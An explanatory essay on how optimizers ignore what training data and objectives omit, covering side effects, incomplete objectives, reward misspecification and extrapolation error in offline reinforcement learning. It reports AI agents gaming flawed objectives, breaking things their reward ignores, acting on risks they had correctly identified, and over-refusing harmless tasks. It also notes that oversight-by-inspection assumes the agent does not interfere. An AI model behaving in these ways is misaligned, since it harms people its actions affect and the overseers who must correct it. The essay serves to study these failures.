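# What an optimizer learns to ignore when training data cover only part of the world

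## What training data can leave out

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The data may be labelled photographs, a log of past decisions, or the system's own scored attempts at a task. Training adjusts the system to increase a score, called the objective. An optimizer is any process that searches for what scores high on an objective. Both the training procedure and a trained system that plans its own actions are optimizers.

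A trained system's actions can affect far more than its training data describe. A delivery robot moves through a whole house, though its score may depend only on where a box ends up. Coverage means how fully the training data represent the situations, actions and outcomes that matter once the system acts. A coverage gap is anything the system's actions affect that the data or the training signal does not describe. Some gaps will always remain. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, whether a person built it or a machine learned it. How a trained system handles a gap depends on what is missing.

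### From reward to behaviour

The mechanism is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes it as learning which action to take in which situation to maximise a numerical reward. Training runs in a loop. The learner, or agent, observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment gives back a reward and a new situation. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and compare the total reward they lead to over a whole run, called the return.

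Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, writes the adjustment as

θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that make up the policy, a for the action, z for the agent's internal summary of what it has observed, r for the reward, and A for the learning algorithm. An event in the world can change the policy only by changing something on the right-hand side. Observations can teach a system to predict what follows an action, but only the reward ranks one result above another.

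*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an example that later work took up. A robot has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper gives no numbers, but in a simple version, delivering the box adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The robot can take a 5-step route that breaks the vase or an 8-step route that avoids it.

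- Short route: 10 − 5 = 5
- Long route: 10 − 8 = 2

The robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. If the vase is worth v to its owner, the short route is worth 5 − v to the owner and the long route is still worth 2, so the owner prefers the long route whenever v is above 3. If the vase is worth only 1, the short route is better even for the owner. The robot compares 5 with 2 whatever v is, so it breaks the vase even when the owner would prefer the long route.

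More training does not help. For example, a simple learner might keep one estimate for each route, start both at 0, and after each run move that route's estimate halfway towards the return. Its estimates for the short route would be 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, approaching 5, and those for the long route would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The vase's value is not part of these calculations, so the estimates would be the same even if the robot's camera recorded every shard.

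An effect can still change the reward indirectly. If the shards jammed the wheels and added four steps, the short route would earn only 1, and the robot would learn to go round even with no term for vases in its objective. Causal influence diagrams make this precise. These graphs have arrows from causes to effects and mark the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximises. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an incentive to observe something exists only if learning it strictly improves expected utility. The robot gains from learning whether a door on the short route is locked, but not from learning v.

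A theorem in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives three conditions under which optimal behaviour may have to respond to a variable. The variable must influence something the agent observes, the agent's decision must be able to influence its utility, and the observation must carry information about that utility beyond what the decision and the other observations provide. A price tag on the vase would fail the third condition even in plain view of the robot's camera, because the price gives no information about the robot's score.

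*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested much the same thing on trained networks. An agent crosses a small grid with a box in its way. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. On the shorter path, the agent pushes the box to a spot from which it cannot move it back; a longer path keeps the box movable. The agent's reward does not depend on the box, but a second score, which the agent never receives, deducts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner. After a million steps of training each, two learning algorithms collected high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. Leike and colleagues expected this, because the shorter path earns more reward. They note that an agent that copes badly with new conditions loses reward and so has an incentive to become more robust, whereas a faulty reward gives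 the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

### Side effects and the frame problem

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. Subtracting points for breaking the vase would discourage only that side effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many other things an agent could damage, including electrical sockets and walls, and that a designer may not be able to list them all. More generally, they say that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, so an agent will disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain on the task. The gain in the example is 3 points, but 0.01 would have the same result. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, since the present state of a room may reflect what people want (somebody put the vase there). Impact penalties build on this idea by reducing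 the reward when an agent changes the world relative to a chosen baseline.

This worry predates deep learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed giving the agent a list of "dont-disturb" conditions. If a listed condition is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. If the list includes the condition that every file has a copy on tape, the planner must either back up a file before deleting it or find another way to free the space. Someone still has to write the list, and the scheme assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state and that each action's description lists everything the action changes. A system that learns from data can't rely on either assumption.

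In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. For example, a logical theory might state that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the theory does not imply that the object is now blue, because it does not rule out that moving an object also changes its colour. Adding a sentence for every property that each action leaves unchanged takes almost M × N sentences for M actions and N properties.

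The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* treats this narrow problem as more or less solved by logics in which a property persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers still dispute the wider problem of how a reasoner could determine what is relevant to an action. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of the cup's location. It does not update the location of a spoon that may be in the cup, because its goal did not involve a spoon.

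Amodei and colleagues mention the connection between the frame problem and side effects only in a footnote, as an intuition, and the connection is limited. The frame problem is about working out what changes, but the robot may predict perfectly that the vase will break and still have no reason to prefer it intact. It also needs a rule against such changes, like the frame conditions in some software tests, which require everything outside the requested change to stay as it was.

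### Four gaps in one room

The example so far contains an unscored effect, meaning an outcome that people care about but that the objective does not depend on. The training data may show the vase breaking hundreds of times without any change in the score. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and drenches pedestrians, which is optimal for an objective that counts travel time.

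Suppose the designer repairs the objective so that breaking the vase subtracts 10 from the score. The short route now earns −5 and the long route still earns 2, so the robot takes the long route. A third route, 4 steps long, goes through the pantry. It earns 6 if the floor is clear and much less if the robot knocks a shelf of glasses to the ground. The objective would score either result correctly, but no training run took this route. The support of a data set is the set of situation-action pairs that the data-collection process produces with more than zero probability. The pantry lies outside it, so any value the robot assigns to that route is an extrapolation from other routes.

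Some gaps in training data become apparent only after a product is released. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. Data can also leave out the effect of an action. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for gulls that would not move, because the cars' software had no information that edging forward startles the birds. Developers later added that information. In one of the grid environments that Leike and colleagues built, agents trained on a single layout were tested with the bridge over the lava shifted by one cell. Their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight at the lava.

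In another version of the example, the pantry is sealed and the owner inspects the room only when the box arrives late, which happens only on the long route. The log then contains long runs marked "vase intact" and short runs with no entry for the vase. If the training software treats a blank as no damage, the short route is back to 5 points and the robot breaks vases again. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the chance of an outcome being recorded depends on the choice made or on the outcome itself. The short route is well inside the support, but a larger log of the same kind would only add more blanks for it.

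In a final case, the owner inspects every run, but every vase in training stands on a red rug, and there are no rugs anywhere else. A policy that avoids vases and a policy that avoids red rugs take the same route in every training room and earn the same return, so the data cannot distinguish them. If a vase stands on a bare floor, the policy that avoids rugs goes straight through it and earns −5 instead of 2. If a rug has no vase on it, the same policy wastes three steps avoiding it. The objective is correct, the record is complete, and vases and rugs both appear constantly, so the only thing missing from the data is a room that has one without the other.

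### Four ways to ignore a vase

Watching the robot break a vase does not reveal why it did so. The robot may detect the vase and predict the shards, but have a policy that gives them no weight. Saisubramanian and colleagues make this point with a scratch on a wall, which an agent may observe without any information that scratches are unwelcome. Changing the objective and retraining can fix this problem. If the robot instead has no data on what happens to vases on the pantry route, it needs new runs, or a description from somebody who knows the pantry, before a penalty for breakage can guide it there.

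A trained network may also no longer represent the vase. Many agents pass camera images through an encoder, a component that compresses each image into a short code. Murphy notes that this can focus the agent on the relevant parts of the signal, but what counts as relevant depends on training. If the encoder is trained only on the delivery reward, it may produce the same code for a room with a vase and the same room without one. A policy that receives only the code must then treat the two rooms alike, however large a penalty the designer adds, until the encoder changes.

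The remaining possibility is that a model has the information but does not act on it. This can be tested in language models, where having the information means only that the model answers correctly when asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on 328 risky scenarios. The models answered correctly more than 98% of the time when asked whether an action described in general terms was risky, but they acted safely in fewer than 26% of the same scenarios when placed in them as agents.

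The 98% score is somewhat suspect because every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Still, adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5's share of safe runs from 18% to 55%, which suggests that the model had usable information it was not applying.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful task with a harmless twin. Its agents operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the twin, the water is at 32 °C. The models questioned with step-by-step reasoning switched on were shown the pages and asked whether to proceed. They answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of the twins, so they were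 telling the two apart. As agents, the same models carried out 18–51% of the harms, and in most of those cases the model had answered "stop" when questioned.

The Claude and GPT models in the study did much better, causing harm in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less. Three of their five configurations finished only 24–66% of the harmless twins. When the user's instruction stated the hazard in a sentence, harmful actions by the other general-purpose models fell to between 1% and 22%, so those models could act on the fact when the user stated it.

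In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that helps separate these cases. They estimate what an agent believes about its situation and how much it values each result, then compute how much less expected value its action has than the best action under those same beliefs and values. In the vase example, suppose the robot's internal state indicates a 90% chance of a vase on the short route, and its past choices imply that it values a broken vase at −10. The short route is then worth 5 − 9 = −4 and the long route 2, so a robot that takes the short route has a gap of 6. A robot that takes it because it gives vases no weight has a gap of 0, since the short route is best by its own values. A robot that wrongly puts the chance of a vase at 10% also has a gap of 0, because under that belief the short route is worth 4.

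In tests with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that had to fetch a key and unlock a door on a grid, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model answered at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three failures that the paper describes, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its way, but the model then moved into the wall. Part of the measured gap may come from poor estimates of the model's goals, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

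## Effects that the objective never scores

The delivery robot gives the vase no weight, but it breaks the vase only because the vase stands on the short route. The same robot would not disturb a vase on a high shelf. An agent is indifferent to anything its objective does not depend on. This indifference is mostly harmless unless there is also pressure on the thing, meaning that the agent can score higher by changing it or by doing something that changes it as a side effect.

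*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comment on Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Optimizing such an objective, Russell wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. The article *Edge instantiation* describes a system that maximizes the number of smiling faces. The objective does not depend on their size, and more faces fit if they are smaller, so the highest-scoring solution makes each face as small as possible.

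The word "often" leaves room for exceptions. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is likely true of a system that maximises something, but less obviously true of one that only has to reach an ordinary value. An AI that maximises widget production gains from controlling more of the world, while one that has to make 15 widgets may simply make them. But if its score depends on the chance of making exactly 15, it can raise that chance by removing whatever might disturb production.

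### A world with a limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which an optimizer destroys things its objective ignores. Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes that people value. True utility measures how good a state is for those people, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The objective rises with only J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest.

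Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource limit rules out states where every attribute is high. Raising any attribute uses some of the resource, and lowering any attribute frees some. A robot changes the state gradually, and the objective approaches the highest value possible in any allowed state. The model does not specify the robot's path.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a particular state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the objective, and then spend that resource on an attribute that the objective counts. The new state would be within the limit and would score higher, so the robot would not yet have reached the highest score. The argument does not depend on how much people value the omitted attribute.

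Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers use the sum of those two as the objective.

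The paper says only that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. Starting values of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being fit that description and use the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). With a floor of 0, a system that raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Objective | True utility |
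|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, diversity falls only one-seventh as fast as revenue rises, because the budget counts squared values and raising a low value uses little of it. When all four values are 5, diversity falls as fast as revenue rises, and true utility is as high as the budget allows. When revenue has reached 7, diversity falls seven times as fast as revenue rises. The objective rises throughout, so someone watching only the objective would not see true utility fall. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the objective and takes 1.86 from true utility.

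The floor of 0 limits the damage in this case. Theorem 2 covers much lower floors. Its condition is that, for every level u, the states within the resource limit that are worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the limit or makes the world worse than u. This condition holds if and only if every incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily low true utility. That is, for any such objective, any omitted attribute and any u, true utility ends up at u or below if the floor of that attribute is low enough.

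The proof of harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. The states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest objective value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can lower an omitted attribute from that state and use the freed resource to raise one the objective includes. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so a robot that keeps optimizing must end up in a state worth less than u.

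A two-attribute example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, can show how lopsided the exchange becomes. The attributes are x and y, perhaps happiness and beauty, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the objective is x alone. With a floor of 0, optimization ends with y at 0 and both x and true utility at about 4.25. If the floor for y were −10 instead, x would end at 4.32 and true utility at −5.68. The robot would take 10 more points of y to gain 0.07 of x. (The recommender's sum of squares cannot show this, because a value below 0 has a positive square and would use up budget instead of freeing it.)

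### When omission does no harm

An attribute omitted from the objective survives if lowering it frees nothing that the objective can use. The delivery robot's route and speed don't depend on the pictures on the walls, so the pictures share no resource with its task. An omitted attribute can also survive when it does share a resource with the task, if taking more of that resource brings no gain. For example, a factory that has to make 15 widgets and has enough steel for 1,000 does not need to take steel from cars.

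If the short and long routes both took 5 steps, the robot would earn 5 points on either, and the vase's survival would depend on some detail such as which route the software lists first. A penalty of 0.01 for breakage would then be enough to save the vase, but it would be too small to offset the 3-point gain in the original example.

The loss of an omitted attribute may also be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people always want more of everything, but a town may have enough street lamps that losing a few does no harm. Even when people value every attribute, reducing one to its minimum can be worthwhile if it increases another. Neth gives a case where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the objective is y alone. Optimization drives x to 0 and y to 5, which is also the best state for people.

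Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition. First, meeting it does not imply that people end up worse off than they started. In the two-attribute example with a floor of 0, the total falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. Second, the condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet optimization can still do harm in such a world.

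Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every allowed state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, if the process settles, it will then settle in a state worse than the starting one. The condition holds when x and y start at 3 and fails when they start at 2.

This is more useful than compactness for judging a real system, because it depends on whether losing all of something would be worse than the present, whatever people got in return. But it is stricter than necessary. The recommender doesn't meet it, since a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else is worth 17.3, more than the original 16. Optimization still lowers the value to 14.14, because it removes well-being as well.

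Optimizing an objective can also do harm even when the objective counts every attribute people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than people would. On the frontier, no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible attribute values are bounded and some state on the frontier is worth only η to people, then optimizing some objective of this kind drives true utility to η or below. For example, a restaurant agent could be trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and its objective could still be highest where the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely.

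The loss in true utility depends on how wrong the objective's weights are. If the recommender's objective gave diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement, optimization would end at a true utility of 18.97, close to the maximum of 20. With a hundredth of the weight, it would end at 14.28, hardly better than if they were left out. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist, but they note that this does not show that training is likely to produce them.

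### Stopping early and changing the objective

The theorems describe optimization that never stops. The recommender does better than its original 16 at every state before revenue and engagement reach 7, so a system that stopped sooner would have done some good.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. The designer conveys a limited amount of information about what people want, and the agent maximises an objective built from it. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly safe, because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. To keep a highly capable agent's results above a safety threshold, the objective must contain an enormous amount of information. The designer has to identify a great many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

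Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. That is a strong assumption, since somebody who dislikes one broken vase will probably dislike the next. They also analyse groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the required information would still be huge if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

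A second result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalized for departing from the harmless starting policies. If some of those policies are actually better than others, optimizing some objective to the right level will improve on the starting point, even with only a small amount of information. The theorem shows that such a level exists but not how to find it.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in the objective then raises true utility, provided the objective weighs the remaining attributes as people do. The recommender, though, would gain nothing. With diversity and well-being frozen at 7, the squares of revenue and engagement can add up to at most 2, which they already do, so true utility would stay at 16 instead of rising to 20. It is also hard to freeze attributes that nobody has listed, which is why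 impact penalties discourage change in general.

Another remedy is for a person to inspect the state at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the ones in its objective.

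At each inspection, the person calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true utility would change per unit of resource spent on it. The new objective covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which guarantees that any small enough change that raises the score also raises true utility. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original objective was initially the right one. When all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the system off. The method requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time between inspections and not to interfere with them.

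Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. Each objective covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The recommender might first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. True utility would rise from 16 to 18, then to 20. Under the model's assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best possible state.

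Neth objects that to choose the right objective each time, a person would need to measure every attribute and true utility. People use simplified objectives because they cannot do that. Neth suggests a more modest rule that requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When things start getting worse, people stop the system, look for a better objective and try again.

This seems more practical, but the decline in true utility may be hard to notice early. When the recommender pushes revenue and engagement from 5 to 6, true utility falls only from 20 to about 19.5. The next one-point increase lowers it by about 3.5.

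### Tests with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more harm under a flawed objective. They trained agents on nine flawed objectives across the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, then judged the results by a separate true reward. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

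The true reward fell for five of the nine objectives. For four of them, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the four was what Pan and colleagues call an error of scope, in which the objective measures only part of the space or time that the agent affects. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In the experiment, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward depended on commute times and acceleration across the simulation, but the objective measured speed only near the merge. This was the only scope error among the nine objectives, so the experiment is evidence that such errors can grow worse as agents become more capable, but only weak evidence that they usually do. Verifiers that check only the requested change can create the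 same problem for language-model agents.

Pan and colleagues give more detail on the change in behaviour for another traffic objective, which used average speed in place of commute time. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck there.

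The pandemic experiment is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because its objective counted health and the economy but omitted the political effects of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were obvious signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular. Testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but its score on the objective stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

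Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid objective rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Increasing network size also does not expose every flawed objective. Another Riverraid objective gave too little weight to smooth flying and caused no problem as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward eventually fell.

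In most of the environments, the flawed objective and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even when optimization went wrong. Seeing the two rise and fall together early in training therefore gives a designer little assurance about what happens later. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the scope error, their best detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 74.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

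In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall with reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that under stronger optimization, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on the true measure peaked and then fell. The true measure was itself a fixed reward model standing in for people. The experiment also did not isolate an omitted attribute, so it supports the pattern in the recommender example more than it supports the explanation that resources moved away from whatever the objective left out.

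## Situations and actions absent from the data

Even with an objective that counts breakage, the delivery robot's estimate of the pantry route's value is a guess, because no training run included that route. Depending on the learning algorithm, the robot may enter the pantry because the estimate is high, or stay out even when the floor is clear.

### How a guess spreads

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying new ones. It suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trying an untested policy is dangerous. Many offline algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. Each log entry gives a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation s′. The algorithm moves its estimate for the logged action towards a target:

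r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′, including actions the log does not contain.

Suppose s′ offers three actions. Two are in the log, and their estimates of 1.0 and 0.8 are accurate. The third never appears in the log, and the network's estimate for it is 1.5, though its true value is 0.2. The maximum is therefore 1.5. If r is 0 and γ is 0.9, the target for the action that led to s′ is 1.35, when it should be 0.9. One step further back, the target is about 1.22 instead of 0.81. The policy learns to go to s′ and take the third action, which gives the agent 0.2 instead of 1.0.

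An agent that could try the third action would soon find the mistake. If it moved its estimate halfway towards the result after each attempt, one attempt would lower the estimate from 1.5 to 0.85, and the agent would go back to the action worth 1.0. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the action, so it never gets a real result to correct the estimate.

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average 0, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the highest estimate is too high by that much on average. With two actions the average overestimate is only 0.56, so the problem gets worse with more actions.

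Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error: the error in a value estimate for situations or actions outside the data. They trained a standard algorithm of the time, DDPG, on fixed logs from a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper, which has to hop forward without falling. They built three logs of a million steps each:

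- The first held everything that another DDPG agent had experienced while it trained with a lot of random noise in its actions, which gave the log wide variety.
- The second grew while a DDPG agent trained, and a second agent learned from the same entries at the same time without acting itself.
- The third came from an agent that had finished training and served as an expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The second log is the most telling, because a large gap appeared in every trial even though the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. With the expert's log, the offline agent overestimated the value of actions the expert never took, so it soon learned to take them, and its value estimates then diverged.

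The proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for that situation. In the example above, the maximum falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the target is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if actions have predictable results and the log consists of complete runs, then from any situation in the log, the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

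The hopper's actions are continuous, so hardly any exact action occurs twice. The neural-network version therefore trains a second network to propose actions like those in the log, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, though simply copying the logged actions did best on the expert's log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported the same weakness in Atari games, where the standard algorithms scored below the policy that had produced their data.

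### How much the data must cover

The coverage ratio measures how far a policy departs from a log. For one situation-action pair, it is how often the policy visits the pair divided by how often the pair appears in the log. A policy's overall ratio is the largest ratio for any pair. If 1% of logged runs go through the pantry, a policy that always goes through the pantry has a ratio of 100. If no logged runs go through the pantry, the ratio is infinite.

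The ratio limits how much an error can grow when the policy is used. Suppose the value estimates have an average squared error of 0.01 across the log. All of that error may come from the 1% of runs that use the pantry, in which case the average squared error in those runs is 1. A policy that always uses the pantry would then have an average squared error 100 times as large as the average across the log.

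*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) compares two requirements that theorists place on data. One of them, all-policy coverage, sets a single finite limit on the ratios of all possible policies. This is hard to meet in a game such as Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. A log of random play would technically meet it, but the limit would be enormous. If a task has 20 moves with four choices each, and every sequence leads to a different position, a policy that always plays the same sequence has a ratio of about 1.1 trillion.

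Single-policy coverage requires a bounded ratio for only one good policy. An expert's log covers the expert's own policy with a ratio of 1, even if the log records no other behavior.

Coverage alone does not make a problem solvable. Che lists a result in which the data cover every policy and the learner can represent every policy's values correctly, yet no algorithm can solve all such problems with a reasonable amount of data. These problems become solvable if the log contains whole runs instead of separately sampled steps.

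### Pessimism

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value needs all-policy coverage, because an overestimate anywhere can lead it to choose a bad action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that single-policy coverage is enough for a pessimistic learner, which scores poorly covered actions low.

A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty of c/√n from the estimate for each action, where n is how many times the action appears in the log and c sets the strength. The square root comes from statistics: the typical error in an average of n independent results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the penalty. With c = 1, and 0 as the lowest possible value, four actions might look like this:

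| Times logged | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.5 | no data | 0 |

The learner chooses the first action. If the third is really worth 1.2, the learner loses 0.2 by being pessimistic. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, the chosen action is worth at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best action's pessimistic score. The best action's score is at most two penalties below its true value. The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however bad its estimates for the other actions are, so it is enough for the data to cover one good policy.

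*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice when an agent can collect new data, which is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The third action would then score 1.7 and the first 1.1, so the agent would try the third and learn its real value. With a fixed log, the same bonus would only make the agent confident in actions it knows little about.

Pessimism also matters when the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports cases in which weakly constrained policies improved on the learned reward while getting worse on the true one.

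The main drawback of pessimism is that it limits how much the learner can improve on the logged behaviour. Many algorithms penalise every departure from the logged actions equally. If most logged drivers are mediocre, such an algorithm mostly copies mediocre driving. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* that algorithms of this kind barely improved on the average logged run when poor runs dominated the data.

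One method gives each log entry a weight, chosen to raise the average reward of the weighted log, which keeps the policy close to only the good runs. Suppose 90 drivers steer at 0 and 10 better drivers steer at 1. The single value with the smallest average squared distance from the data is 0.1. If each of the better drivers counts 81 times, that value becomes 0.9. Reweighting improved results across 72 such data sets, but it needs at least a few good runs.

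Pessimism can also leave a learner with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example with a new prompt and two candidate responses. Some reward functions that fit the training data assign the first response a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and others do the reverse. The lowest possible reward is 0 for both, so a learner that picks the response with the highest worst-case reward cannot choose between them, even though one is right.

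### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the data can do much more than prevent overestimates. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with wrong ones and trained offline algorithms on the result. They separately tried setting every reward to zero, using random numbers between 0 and 1, and reversing the sign of the true rewards. Many of the trained policies still performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

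In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a key and loses 1 for touching lava. The logged runs are often poor, and any run that touches lava ends early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The algorithm starts every value at the lowest possible return and subtracts a penalty that shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state and action appear in the data. When trained on three different wrong rewards, it learned the same policy each time, which went to the key. A policy that copied the data failed.

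Suppose a run lasts up to 20 steps, the lowest possible reward per step is −1, and every logged reward has been set to zero. A run that hits lava after 5 steps leaves 15 steps with no data, and the algorithm assigns −1 to each, for a total of −15. A run that ends at the key has data for all 20 steps and loses only the small count penalties. The points where the log stops therefore contain information about keys and lava that the rewards lack.

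Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, under a hidden constraint to stay within the support of the data for the whole run. The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm must do nearly as well as possible under every reward that agrees with the given one on the data. One of those rewards includes a huge penalty for leaving the support, so the algorithm has to avoid leaving it.

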